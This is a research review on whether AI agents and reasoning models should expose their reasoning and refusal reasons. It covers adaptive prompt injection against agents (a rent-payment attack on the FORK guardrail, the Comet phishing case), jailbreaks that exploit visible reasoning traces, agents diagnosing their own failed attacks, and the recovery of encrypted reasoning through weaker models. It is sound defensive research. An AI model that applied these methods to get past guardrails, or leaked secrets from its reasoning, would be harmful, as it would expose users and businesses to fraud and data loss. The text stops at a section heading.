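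### Stopping without saying why

Guardio recommends that AI browsers reveal less of their reasoning and stop "without explaining exactly why". It also calls for safer default settings and firm limits on what agents can do, and says companies should run the same kind of loop themselves to find weaknesses before criminals do. An agent could have all of those other protections and still explain its decisions.

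Perplexity could withhold the explanations fairly easily, since the model runs on its own servers, but it would be harder to hide the agent's actions. When Comet read the page's structure in the third round, the researchers took this as a sign that the page had passed the visual check. The browser has to receive the command to read the structure before it can carry it out, so an attacker who controls the computer could see the command even without the explanations. Watching which checks the agent runs would give the attacker some idea of how far each version of the page had got.

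The remedy would immediately make things worse for honest users. In the first round, Comet correctly told the pet-shop customer that the page looked like phishing, which probably saved their password. If Comet had stopped without explaining why, the customer would still have wanted the refund and wouldn't have known whether the website was down, the browser had malfunctioned or the shop was fake. They might well have logged in themselves and given the scammer their password.

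Guardio's word "exactly" allows a compromise in which Comet always gives the same warning, such as "This page may be a scam, so I have not entered your password." The customer would be warned, and an attacker would learn little more than from the refusal alone. But Comet will sometimes flag a genuine shop, and the customer would then have to decide whether to overrule it without knowing why it objected.

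## Controlled experiments that vary what the attacker can read

Guardio never repeated its attack on Comet with the explanations removed, but researchers have made similar comparisons in controlled experiments on other systems. The closest comparison on agents is the FORK study, in which Man and colleagues compared guardrails that explain their rejections with guardrails that don't. Their attacker reads every refusal message but not the agent's reasoning trace. In other experiments, researchers have varied whether the attacker can read the trace.

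### The rent payment in practice

In Man and colleagues' rent example, an attacker adds a bank account to a landlord's notice of a 100-euro increase. They ran the example with a fixed refusal and with FORK's messages. In the run with the fixed refusal, the agent tried to update the rent payment with the attacker's account and a false amount. The guardrail blocked the change and returned only the message "This request can't be completed as-is." The agent concluded that it could not update the rent at all and advised the user to verify the notice. The rent stayed at 1,100 euros in all five attempts.

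In the FORK run, the attacker's false payment details confused the agent into trying to change the user's Spotify subscription. The guardrail's reply identified that payment as the subscription and gave the number of the rent payment. The agent then raised the rent to 1,200 euros without changing the recipient. The attacker planted another false claim about the recipient, but the agent ignored it. FORK's agent completed the rent increase in four of five attempts.

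The recorded runs don't include the explanation that prompts the attacker to forge a second record, so that part of the example only illustrates the concern. The two runs also began with different mistakes by the agent, so they are only loosely comparable. The helpful message repeated two account numbers. This attacker could already see the user's payments, but in another setting, repeating the numbers might itself have leaked private information.

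### What the attacker can see and change

In the main version of the test, the attacker sits between an honest user and the agent. At each step, the attacker sees the agent's actions, its tool results and the guardrail's responses. The attacker can then rewrite the user's next message and the tool results before the agent reads them. The attacker cannot see the agent's reasoning trace or the guardrail's private reasons and instructions. A scammer who controls only a web page can see and change far less.

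The guardrail's one advantage over this attacker is that it receives the user's original request through a protected channel, along with a description of the agent's job from the business that runs it. Only these two sources can authorize an action with new consequences. The landlord's notice can supply the new rent, because the user asked the agent to apply it, but it cannot authorize a new recipient.

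In a second version of the test, the attacker is the user, so every request is harmful and there is no legitimate task to protect.

### How the guardrail learns what to say

FORK builds up a set of written instructions, which Man and colleagues call skills, without retraining any model. Decision skills specify when the guardrail should approve or reject an action, and disclosure skills specify what its response should contain after a rejection. One disclosure skill covers rejections based on a secret list, such as a list of approved payment destinations. The response may state that the requested destination is not approved, but it may not confirm or deny whether any other destination is. Otherwise an attacker could work out the list by trying one destination after another, even though each answer would reveal little.

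The training material was 65 pairs of tasks in four simulated environments. Each pair put a harmless task and a harmful one in the same environment with the same tools. For example, both tasks might involve changing a scheduled payment, so a guardrail that blocked every such change would stop a theft but also fail an honest user. The attacker got five tries at each harmful task and could read all the messages from its earlier tries. A program then checked the simulated accounts and files for changes, because an agent may claim to have done something that it hasn't.

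After each round, language models compared the successes with the failures and revised the skills. The guardrail could get a rule against the kind of message an attacker had exploited, or a rule in favor of a message that had helped an agent finish its honest task. The attacker also kept a set of skills, which it could revise using only what a real attacker would see.

The attacker and the guardrail took turns improving, with four rounds each. A guardrail trained only against the latest attacker may become worse at stopping earlier ones, so FORK kept every version of both and chose opponents from the whole pool. Let M_ij be the share of harmful tasks that attacker version i completes against guardrail version j. If the attacker picks its versions with probabilities x and the guardrail picks its versions with probabilities y, the attacker's average success rate is xᵀMy. FORK looks for the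 x that maximizes the attacker's lowest success rate across all possible y, and the y that minimizes the attacker's highest success rate across all possible x.

Suppose attacker A succeeds 60% of the time against guardrail 1 and 20% against guardrail 2, while attacker B has the opposite rates. Each side does best by using its two options equally often, which gives an average attack success rate of 40%. The next guardrail then trains against both attackers, instead of learning to stop one and losing to the other.

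On the training pairs, attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% against the initial guardrail to 32.7% after its second update. Two more updates brought no further improvement, so Man and colleagues kept the version from the second update.

### The test on 677 scenarios

Man and colleagues then froze the skills and tested them on 677 scenarios adapted from published tests. In 474, an attacker interferes with an honest user's task, and in the other 203 the user is the attacker. GLM-5, a model that had played no part in the training, played the attacker. It made five separate attempts at each scenario, which counted as a success if any attempt worked. The attacker could adapt to messages within an attempt but did not carry lessons over to the next one.

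In the 474 scenarios with an honest user, attackers succeeded 78.4% of the time against agents with no guardrail, averaged over three agents. FORK reduced this to 14.1%. The best competing guardrail, TS-Guard, which also returns its analysis to the agent, reduced it to 55.0%. Agents protected by FORK still completed about 86% of their legitimate tasks while under attack.

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often against the same agents. On AgentDojo, where the planted instructions never change in response to the agent, attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against unguarded agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 474 scenarios, they succeeded 66.3% and 73.9% of the time, respectively. The attacker's ability to read and adapt explains only part of that gap, because the attacker in the 474 scenarios could also rewrite the user's messages.

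The drop from 78.4% to 14.1% is also a poor measure of the messages' effect, because FORK changed which actions the guardrail approves. For the agent running Qwen3-Next-80B, attackers succeeded 95.0% of the time without a guardrail. An untrained guardrail running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and giving only a fixed refusal cut this to 22.8%, while the full FORK system cut it to 22.1%. For that agent, nearly all of the protection came from the basic instruction to check each action against sources the attacker can't alter.

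### Silence, explanations and learned messages

A more direct test of the messages used the same Qwen agent but ran the guardrail on a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. It covered the 474 scenarios with an honest user.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Untrained, fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Untrained, explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
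| FORK, learned decisions and messages | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Both untrained guardrails started from the same instructions about what to block. The one that explained itself also had hand-written rules for its messages, which barred it from revealing how it detects attacks and from suggesting steps that an attacker could satisfy just by making a claim. Even so, explaining raised attack success by 9 points, or about 43 scenarios, and raised agents' completion of legitimate tasks by only 1.5 points.

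Man and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A rough calculation that treats the scenarios as independent puts the increase between 3 and 15 points. The true uncertainty may be larger because many scenarios share an environment, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

It is less clear that the attacker's reading caused the increase. The agent also receives the guardrail's message, and in the rent example it is the agent that looks for a second record. An attacker who had planted a forged record in advance would not need to read anything. On AgentDojo, where the attacker never sees the messages, hand-written explanations also raised attack success, from 1.2% to 2.7%. This increase is small in percentage points but proportionally larger than the one in the main test. An experiment could settle this by showing the explanation to the agent and a fixed sentence to the attacker,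 but none of the test conditions did so.

Man and colleagues hid the messages from the attacker during training. The resulting guardrail later allowed 39.5% of attacks by an attacker who could read the messages, no better than the untrained guardrail with hand-written rules. Developers apparently have to test explanations on attackers who read them to find out which are safe.

With the full FORK guardrail, the attack success rate was only 0.8 points higher than with silence, a difference of about four scenarios, and the agent completed 9.8 points more legitimate tasks under attack. However, this version had learned new decision rules as well as new messages.

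Another comparison, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, kept the learned decision rules the same and changed only the message. With a fixed refusal, attackers succeeded in 22.6% of scenarios and the agent completed 60.1% of its legitimate tasks. With learned messages, attackers succeeded in 22.1% and the agent completed 86.1%. The agent also needed about a quarter fewer tool calls per completed task, presumably because it tried fewer repairs that the guardrail would reject. In this test, Guardio's remedy of stopping without explanation would have lowered legitimate task completion by 26 percentage points without making the agent safer.

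That result may not be robust, because FORK's learned guardrail came from a single training run, and an attacker who practiced against it for longer might find messages to exploit. Man and colleagues also don't report comparing silence with explanations in the scenarios where the user is the attacker. In those scenarios, every explanation goes to the person trying to get around the guardrail, and no honest user benefits.

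### Hiding the trace from a jailbreaker

The best-known comparison for chat models comes from *AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which tested an automated jailbreak on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to ten tries for each harmful request. The attacker could read the model's exposed reasoning and its answer in one condition, and only the answer in the other. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of requests.

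| Model and test | Requests | Successes, reasoning shown | Successes, reasoning hidden | Average queries, shown | Average queries, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, AdvBench | 50 | 50 | 48 | 1.70 | 1.86 |
| o4-mini, StrongReject | 54 | 52 | 51 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| o4-mini, HarmBench | 50 | 50 | 48 | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.7, AdvBench | 50 | 48 | 46 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.7, StrongReject | 54 | 51 | 49 | 1.56 | 1.76 |
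| Claude 3.7, HarmBench | 50 | 46 | 43 | 1.76 | 1.98 |

Hiding the reasoning lowered the attacker's success rate in all six rows, for example from 100% to 96% for o4-mini on AdvBench. The overall rate fell from 96.4% to 92.5% (from about 297 to about 285 successes out of 308). The attacker also needed slightly more queries in every row. The direction is consistent, but one row differs by a single request, and both models faced the same 154 requests. The rough 95% range for the overall difference is from almost zero to 7.5 percentage points.

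The two models probably exposed different kinds of text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet displayed its raw reasoning, while OpenAI offered only summaries of o4-mini's. Hiding the text reduced the attacker's successes by seven against Claude and five against o4-mini. The difference between these reductions is too small to show that summaries are safer than raw reasoning.

The result is limited by a *ceiling effect*, meaning that scores were already so close to the maximum that an improvement could hardly show. With the reasoning visible, only 11 of the 308 attacks failed. Many worked on the first try, before the attacker had any refusal to learn from. With o4-mini, this happened on 38 of the 50 AdvBench requests and 31 of the 50 HarmBench requests.

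The difference looks larger when counted in failures, which more than doubled from 11 to 23 when the reasoning was hidden. The odds of success were 27 to 1 (297 to 11) with the reasoning visible and about 12.4 to 1 (285 to 23) without it, so seeing the reasoning multiplied the odds by about 2.2. If the same factor applied to a harder target, on which attackers who can't see the reasoning succeed half the time, seeing it would raise their odds from even to 2.2 to 1, a success rate of about 69%. Nobody has shown that the factor would stay the same, but a four-point gap when success rates are near 100% is compatible with a much larger gap on harder targets.

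The age of the models also limits how well *AutoRAN*'s results apply to current products. A model that resists more attacks gives the attacker more failures to study, which could make its reasoning more useful to the attacker. But if the model stops for sound reasons, the attacker may find nothing useful to change.

Attackers have also improved since Liang and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters as the attacker. By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an attacker with about as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). It reliably broke OpenAI's earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. An attacker that strong might guess the reasons for a refusal without seeing them, or it might use them better than a small model could.

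Other jailbreaks from 2025 show that attackers could use exposed reasoning but didn't always need it. Liang and colleagues report that H-CoT, an attack published that year by Kuo and colleagues, worked from reasoning that the target models had exposed. The attack in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does not rely on reading the target models' safety reasoning, and it reached success rates of 94% to 100% on four models.

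### Removing the reasoning from an agent's own diagnosis

A test on newer agents, against which attacks fail more often, found a larger effect. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, studied automated attacks that alternate between working out why the last attempt failed and writing the next one. In their most successful method, the agent under attack explains in the same session why the attempt failed, and a separate model writes the next one. To test what the agent's reasoning contributed, they removed it from the session and kept the rest of the history.

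The attack success rate fell in every case. For Claude Opus 4.7, it fell from 31% to 17% on prompt injections and from 42% to 25% on harmful requests made directly to the agent. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 82% to 67% on prompt injections and from 71% to 65% on direct requests.

This shows that the reasoning held useful information that the agent's actions and their results did not. But the outside attacker never read the reasoning, only the diagnosis that the agent used it to produce. Showing the attacker the reasoning itself could have a larger or smaller effect.

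The experiment also suggests that hiding the trace may not be enough, because an agent that can still consult its earlier reasoning may reveal the useful part when asked why it stopped. In the same study, agents were much more willing to explain a failure than to write the next attack. They refused in 47.8% of tasks when they had to do both, compared with 13.9% when a separate model wrote the attack. Training an agent not to write attacks therefore may not stop it from explaining its refusals to an attacker.

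An outside attacker may do almost as well without the agent's help. When Kang and colleagues had a separate session diagnose each failed attempt using only a record of it, attacks succeeded 57.3% of the time overall, compared with 63.2% when the agent diagnosed itself. Self-diagnosis helped more with prompt injections (7.4 points) than with direct requests (2.9 points), perhaps because more can go wrong when an attack depends on outside content and several tool calls.

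The exact size of the reasoning effect is uncertain. The paper refers readers to its supplementary material for the number of tasks. GPT-5.1's success rates with full reasoning also differ from the main results for the same agent software (66.1% for injections and 85.5% for direct requests), presumably because the test without reasoning used a different selection of tasks.

### What attackers learn without reading the reasoning

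Even if a company hides all of an agent's reasoning, attackers can learn from what the agent does. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that could see an agent's tool calls and messages but not its private reasoning. The attacker could plant several injections during one task and change the later ones in response to the agent's behavior. It succeeded in 460 of 1,187 cases (38.75%) with this feedback and 351 (29.57%) without it.

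That 9-point increase is about as large as the one FORK's hand-written explanations produced, although the agents and attackers were different. It may overstate how much feedback helps, because the attacker had trained with feedback and might have learned to depend on it. An attacker trained without it could have narrowed the gap.

Wallace and colleagues found a similar benefit when they gave attackers equal numbers of queries. An attacker that saw the result of each attempt before writing the next did better than one that made independent attempts, especially when both had many queries. However, the results could include judges' assessments and the probabilities the model had assigned to its words, which customers of a commercial agent would not normally see. The comparison does not isolate the value of seeing the agent's reasoning.

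In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker feedback closer to what Guardio's researchers had from Comet. The attacker targeted agents that operate a computer. It saw the screen, the agent's actions, its narration and, where available, a reasoning summary, and it learned whether each attack had worked. With ten attempts per case, feedback raised success against Gemini 3.5 Flash from 4 of 50 cases (8%) to 14 (28%). An attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had less reason to notice anything wrong. This comparison also removed all the feedback at once, so it is unclear how much the narration and summaries contributed.

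Attackers could also reuse what they learned. The system turned failures into general written lessons, and lessons from Claude Opus 4.6 improved attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash without feedback from either model. In a separate test on 50 cases with a new kind of task, the accumulated lessons raised success by 8 to 20 points. Hiding an agent's reasons may therefore give a company limited protection while attackers can practice on a competitor's agent that reveals more.

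The amount of detail in the feedback can also matter. *Proteus* (2026) reports that, in a small test of malicious add-ons for agents, an attacker's success rate fell from 80% to 60% when the attacker received only a score instead of specific findings.

### Defenses tested against attackers who can read

Some defenses hold up well even when attackers can read a lot. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gave its attacker up to ten tries at each of 195 scenarios. After each failure, the attacker saw the agent's reasoning and proposed actions, as well as the defense's reasoning and verdicts. This kind of test follows from Kerckhoffs's principle.

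Before the agent reads what a tool returns, PIPES checks whether each piece of information is something its source should supply and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. For example, a restaurant may describe its own food, but it may not set its rating on a delivery platform. Knowing this rule doesn't let the restaurant's owner supply information as the platform.

Averaged over six sets of tasks, PIPES reduced attack success from 84.7% to 2.3% for an agent running Gemma 4 31B, and from 21.6% to 1.1% for one running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents' average performance on legitimate tasks did not fall. An ordinary guardrail that reviewed each proposed action let through an average of about 21% of attacks on the Gemma agent. It also blocked more legitimate work than PIPES did. On two of the six sets, the share of legitimate tasks the Gemma agent completed with this guardrail fell from 95%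 to 70%.

Kariyappa and colleagues did not repeat the test with an attacker who couldn't see the reasoning, so their results don't show how much seeing it helped. Access to the reasoning didn't guarantee success, however. Even without a defense, the agent running GPT-5.6 Luna resisted nearly four attacks in five. The attacker ran on Gemma 4 31B throughout, and a stronger model with the same access might have done better.

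Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar reduction by training the agent itself. They trained it against attackers that were improving at the same time, then on examples of other models completing tasks safely under attack. Attack success fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, while the share of tasks completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. The attacker in that test could respond to everything the agent visibly did but never saw its private reasoning.

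## Private and dangerous content in reasoning traces

An agent's reasoning trace can include a user's personal data, a business's secrets or dangerous instructions that the final answer leaves out. Several research groups have measured how often this happens by checking traces and answers separately.

Most of these studies count what traces contain but don't test who could read them, and text in a trace can do harm only if the wrong person reads it. The studies also mostly count personal data rather than a model's reasons for refusing, so they are indirect evidence on whether a trace helps an attacker get past a guardrail.

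### Personal data in traces

A personal agent has to judge which of its user's details to share, such as giving the user's age to a doctor's office but not to a restaurant. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested this judgment in 13 open-weight models, eight of them reasoning models. They combined 20 invented user profiles, each containing 26 details, with eight situations to make 4,160 questions. For each question, the model saw the whole profile and decided whether to share one detail. They instructed the model to replace personal data in its reasoning with placeholders, such as the word "name" in brackets.

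Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder instead of private data in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5.4%. Private data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model, and in about half for six of the eight. The share of traces containing private data is the fairer measure, because a trace that never mentions the detail needs no placeholder. For example, s1-32B used placeholders in under 1% of its traces, but only 19% of them contained private data.

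The researchers read 100 of the leaking traces to find the causes of the leaks. In about three-quarters, the model had simply stated the private detail, for example by noting that the user was 34 before considering whether to share their age. Leaks in answers had other causes, most often the model misjudging what the situation called for.

Green and colleagues then forced three of the models to reason for longer. Increasing the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens made the answers more private by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of traces containing private data rose by 12.35 points. The models also became less likely to share anything, which made two of the three less useful, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, because they left out details they should have shared. Keeping private data in the trace instead of the answer helps the user if nobody else can read the trace.

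Other people can sometimes see a model's reasoning. Green and colleagues found that, on average, 5.55% of the reasoning models' answers contained stray reasoning. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a restaurant the user's age, then started reasoning again in the visible answer and wrote that the user was 41. They also tried to extract the reasoning with a simple prompt injection. Because the user's profile was also in the model's input, they compared this attack with one on the input. In 24.7% of cases, the attack on the reasoning revealed at least one private detail that the attack on the input did not.

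As a remedy, they paused each model after its reasoning, replaced the personal data with placeholders, and let it answer from the edited trace. The answers became 3.13 points more private but 8.13 points less useful. Much of that loss may be avoidable, because it came from making the model work from the edited text. A company could let the model work from the original and edit only the copy that people see. Any stored original would still contain the personal data, however, and Panfilov and colleagues recovered secrets from published logs.

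### A password in the summary

*Leaky Thoughts* covered only open-weight models. The large closed products show summaries of the reasoning instead. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) found a case where these summaries were no safer than the full reasoning.

In 500 test scenarios, a model's instructions contained a piece of confidential information and a password. The model had to give the information to anyone who supplied the password, refuse everyone else, and never reveal the password. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed neither secret in its 500 answers to ordinary requests without the password. But the summaries of its reasoning, which Google's API also returned, often contained the password.

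In one scenario, a user asks for a password-protected campfire story but admits to having forgotten the password. The reasoning summary contains the story's title and the password, followed by an explanation that the user can't have the story without the password. The answer below the summary is a polite and correct refusal.

A good summary of the reasoning would include the password, because the decision depended on it. The condition is also easy to forge, since anyone who has read the password can type it into the next message. Sam and colleagues did not try submitting a leaked password, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave out the information in 94.8% of cases where the user supplied the right one.

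The harm from such a summary depends on whose secret it contains. A user who sees their own home address in their own agent's summary learns nothing new. The danger is to a business that builds a service on the model, gives the model instructions customers aren't meant to see, and shows those customers the summaries. Google returns summaries only on request, so the business can avoid this leak by not requesting them or not displaying them.

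That would not be enough to protect the secret. When the researchers added a standard jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept both secrets out of its answer in only 40.4% of cases. Sam and colleagues suggest having a separate program check passwords, and perhaps giving the model no access to confidential information.

### Private conclusions from ordinary records

Keeping a secret out of an agent's input doesn't protect it if the agent can infer it from other data. Suppose an agent prepares an expense report from a user's bank statement, calendar, contacts and search history. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch appointment, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about non-compete agreements. The user's manager needs only the cost of the lunch, but the agent may add that the user seems to be looking for another job.

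Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, built 1,000 artificial cases of this kind. In each, no single record revealed the sensitive conclusion, and the agent could finish its task without mentioning that conclusion. They ran Qwen3-32B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on every case, with reasoning off and then on. Without reasoning, 89.4% of answers revealed the conclusion. With reasoning, 81.4% of answers and 82.4% of traces revealed it.

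The cases were built to invite this mistake, so the rates don't indicate how often it happens in ordinary use. It is more informative to look at where the conclusion appeared in the 4,000 pairs of traces and answers:

| Where the private conclusion appeared | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both trace and answer | 2,855 |
| Trace only | 440 |
| Answer only | 402 |
| Neither | 303 |

Hiding every trace would have prevented 440 of the 3,697 leaks, or about 12%. In the rest, the agent put the conclusion in its answer, where the manager would see it anyway.

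Private conclusions appeared in 67.7% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's traces, the lowest rate of the four models. The other three ranged from 81.6% to 90.4%. Google does not return raw traces for its Gemini 3 models, so the traces tested were probably summaries. Summarizing may have removed some of the private conclusions, but the model itself could also explain the lower rate.

With reasoning on, telling the models to disclose only what the task required lowered the share of leaking answers somewhat, to 69.8%. Qiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to leave out unnecessary conclusions, which lowered its share of leaking answers from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of 500 cases with reasoning off. They do not report whether either method reduced leaks in reasoning traces.

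### Dangerous content behind a refusal

Personal data in a trace becomes a problem when someone other than the user reads it, but dangerous content is often a problem even if only the user does. A user who asks for help with a crime may get a refusal but find the help in the trace above it.

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked how to poison someone's food. In its reasoning trace, GLM-Z1-9B, a small open-weight model, considered doses and ways to avoid detection. In its answer, it refused and told the user to contact emergency services if anyone was in danger.

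To find out how common this is, the researchers gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each, drawn from public collections that include harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two of the 15, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also scored every trace and every answer on twenty kinds of harm, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe). On average, traces were rated more harmful than answers for all 15 models, but the largest difference was only 0.0278 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

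The 0.0278 figure looks small because it averages twenty scores, most of which are irrelevant to any given prompt. Added up, the difference is about half a point per prompt (20 × 0.0278 = 0.556). This could equally come from traces that jump from 1 to 5 on one kind of harm in about one prompt in seven, or from slightly worse traces on most prompts. Three small open-weight models accounted for the largest share of severe failures. Li and colleagues also found the reverse, in which a harmless-looking trace led to a harmful answer.

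*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another collection, which contains 5,000 sets of a prompt, a trace and an answer. Three models, by majority vote, labeled 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers unsafe. The researchers wanted a varied set of examples for testing guardrails, so these percentages are not estimates for normal products. More than half of the 1,993 prompts were unsafe, and two of the four models that responded to them were versions with their refusals deliberately removed.

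### Filters that screen traces

A company that wants to show traces can filter them first. Wu and colleagues used the *TRACE* collection to test how well 18 guardrail models detect dangerous content. They gave each model an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of unsafe texts the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The models averaged 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on traces.

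Most of the guard models were trained to judge prompts and answers, which may explain why they did worst on traces. The best one, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84.3 on traces but missed about 14% of the unsafe ones and flagged about 16% of the safe ones. Its score fell to 38.9 when users had disguised their requests in one particular way.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) compared several lightweight filters for personal data. The researchers first put invented data of 11 kinds, from names to credit card numbers, in the input of six models, and then asked the models for it. They ran 100 tests for each kind of data and each model. The models repeated the data in 52.3% of tests when asked directly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. The two requests also differed in wording, so the reasoning may not account for all of the increase.

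The table shows how well five filters detected the repeated data, averaged over the six models. The weighted F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and counts a credit card number nine times as much as a name.

| Filter | Share of leaks caught | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns, such as "@" for an email address | 41.4% | 0.632 |
| Simple classifier based on word frequencies | 32.1% | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2, a small model that finds names and similar items | 56.0% | 0.841 |
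| OpenAI's o4-mini as a judge | 49.2% | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus as a judge | 84.8% | 0.741 |

Claude Opus caught the most leaks overall, while GLiNER2 was better at catching the most sensitive ones. The best choice also depended on which model wrote the text. Claude Opus was almost perfect on Llama 3.3, with a weighted score of 0.998, but scored 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1, where the fixed patterns did best with 0.637. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning changes the form the data takes. A company would therefore have to test a filter on its own model's traces and retest it when the model changes.

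These filters look for data copied from the input. They would probably miss a conclusion such as "the user is looking for another job", which appears in none of the records. They would also let through "The address does not match", which helps someone improve a fake login page. Even a perfect privacy filter would not remove that sentence, because it contains no personal data and nothing dangerous in itself.

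### Steering the model away from leaks

Another approach changes what the model writes in the first place. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. In *SALT*, Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) averaged these numbers separately for questions where the trace had leaked private data and questions where it had not. The difference between the two averages was a direction associated with leaking. They shifted the model's internal numbers away from this direction just before it began to reason, which required no retraining.

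They tested this on 2,912 of the questions from Leaky Thoughts. The share of traces with leaks fell from 72.7% to 59.5% for QwQ-32B and from 38.5% to 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. QwQ-32B's answers became slightly more useful, and Llama's became about 6% less useful. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters had the largest relative reduction, 31.2%, but its share was already low and fell from 7.7% to 5.3%. That model scored only about 0.11 out of 1 for usefulness, so its low leak rate has little practical value.

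Such rates also depend heavily on the method. Green and colleagues found private data in 55% of QwQ-32B's traces, and Batra and colleagues found it in 73% before steering, although both used questions from the same set. That 18-point gap is larger than the 13-point improvement from steering.

Li and colleagues used a similar method against dangerous content, with a separate direction for each of twenty kinds of harm. They applied a direction only when the model's internal state looked closer to the unsafe examples than to the safe ones. In the best case, this reduced unsafe traces by 77.2%. The model with the best balance of safety and ability produced 40.8% fewer unsafe traces and answers in total and kept 97.7% of its accuracy on general tests. For the smallest of the three models they steered, the reduction on one test set was only 10.8%.

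Steering has an advantage over filtering the display, because data that never enters the trace can't appear in a stored log. But steering requires access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a closed model through an API doesn't have. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can leave steering out. Steering also changes the text that a company might want to monitor for bad behavior.

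### What a summary removes

Summaries can remove some information very effectively. In *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied whether traces reveal which texts a model was trained on, much as Shokri and colleagues had done with numerical explanations. They gave models passages from books and scientific papers and asked for the next word. Traces tended to read like confident recall when the model had probably seen the passage in training, and like hesitant guessing when the passage was new. The researchers scored each trace by which style it resembled more.

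The traces revealed more than the answers did. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of new passages, the method identified 22.0% of the familiar book passages when it used Claude Sonnet 4's traces and 11.9% when it used the answers. For scientific papers, the figures were 18.9% and 8.7%. Guessing with the same false-positive rate would identify 5%.

In a smaller test with 200 book passages, Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite Claude's traces as short summaries. At the same threshold, the share of familiar passages the method identified fell from 33% to 5%, no better than guessing. Its overall accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 68.5%. The summaries prevented the most confident identifications but still revealed something about what the model had seen. The test included only 100 new passages, and about five of them determined the threshold, so the drop to exactly 5% may be partly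 luck.

The traces in this test were probably already summaries, because Anthropic stopped returning raw reasoning text to developers with its Claude 4 models. Using OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5 mini, the method also identified 27.0% of familiar book passages in the larger test. Ordinary product summaries may therefore keep enough of the original style to reveal this information, and a company that wants to hide it may need to shorten the text further.

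Shortening works here because much of the clue is in the trace's wording, and a summary can drop every "wait" and "perhaps" without losing the content. Gemini's password was different because it was part of the content. An agent's reason for distrusting a page is also part of the content, so an attacker could still learn exactly what to fix from a summary short enough to hide the model's hesitation.

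A company could instead tell the summarizer what to leave out, much as the guardrail in the FORK study learned which reasons it could safely give in its refusal messages. None of these studies tested that. The password scenarios would be an easy first test, since a text search can show whether a summary contains the password.

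## Observed attempts to recover hidden reasoning

Summaries and filters protect a reasoning trace only while the original stays hidden, and in the summer of 2026 it often didn't. Researchers recovered reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had encrypted. In the same month, thousands of OpenAI accounts were being used to extract encrypted reasoning in a similar way, apparently to train a competing model. Other researchers showed that a competitor could get much of the benefit of the hidden text without recovering it.

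### Blocks that the wrong models could read

A company's servers have to decrypt an encrypted reasoning block before the model can continue from it. Panfilov and colleagues found that a block from one conversation also worked in other conversations, in other customers' accounts and usually with other models, apparently because each company encrypted all its blocks with a single key.

Being able to switch models mattered most. The companies had trained their strongest models to keep their reasoning private, but some of their cheaper models had weaker safeguards. The researchers gave encrypted reasoning blocks from the strong models to cheaper models from the same company and got them to write out the contents. They did not have to break the encryption or persuade the strong model to reveal anything.

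In tests in early July 2026, every Gemini model could read every other Gemini model's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read one another's reasoning and that of older models. Among the Claude models, only Fable 5 produced reasoning blocks that the others couldn't read.

The companies don't publish the original traces, so the researchers could not check the recovered text word for word and compared lengths instead. On 120 programming problems, the recovered text was usually about as long as the original reasoning, based on the company's own token count. A model could invent text of the right length, but some of the text recovered from public logs contained secrets, such as API keys, that appeared nowhere else in the conversation and that a model would be very unlikely to invent.

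Some of the recovered reasoning was hard to follow. GPT-5 wrote parts of it in clipped, repetitive fragments, and the researchers saw this more often in OpenAI's models than in Claude or Gemini. An attacker trying to learn why a model refused might learn less from such a trace than from a clear summary.

The hidden reasoning could also be dangerous when the answer was not. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 about car theft, its answer advised car makers on how to prevent it, but its recovered reasoning discussed which cars were vulnerable and how thieves exploit them.

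### Secrets in published logs

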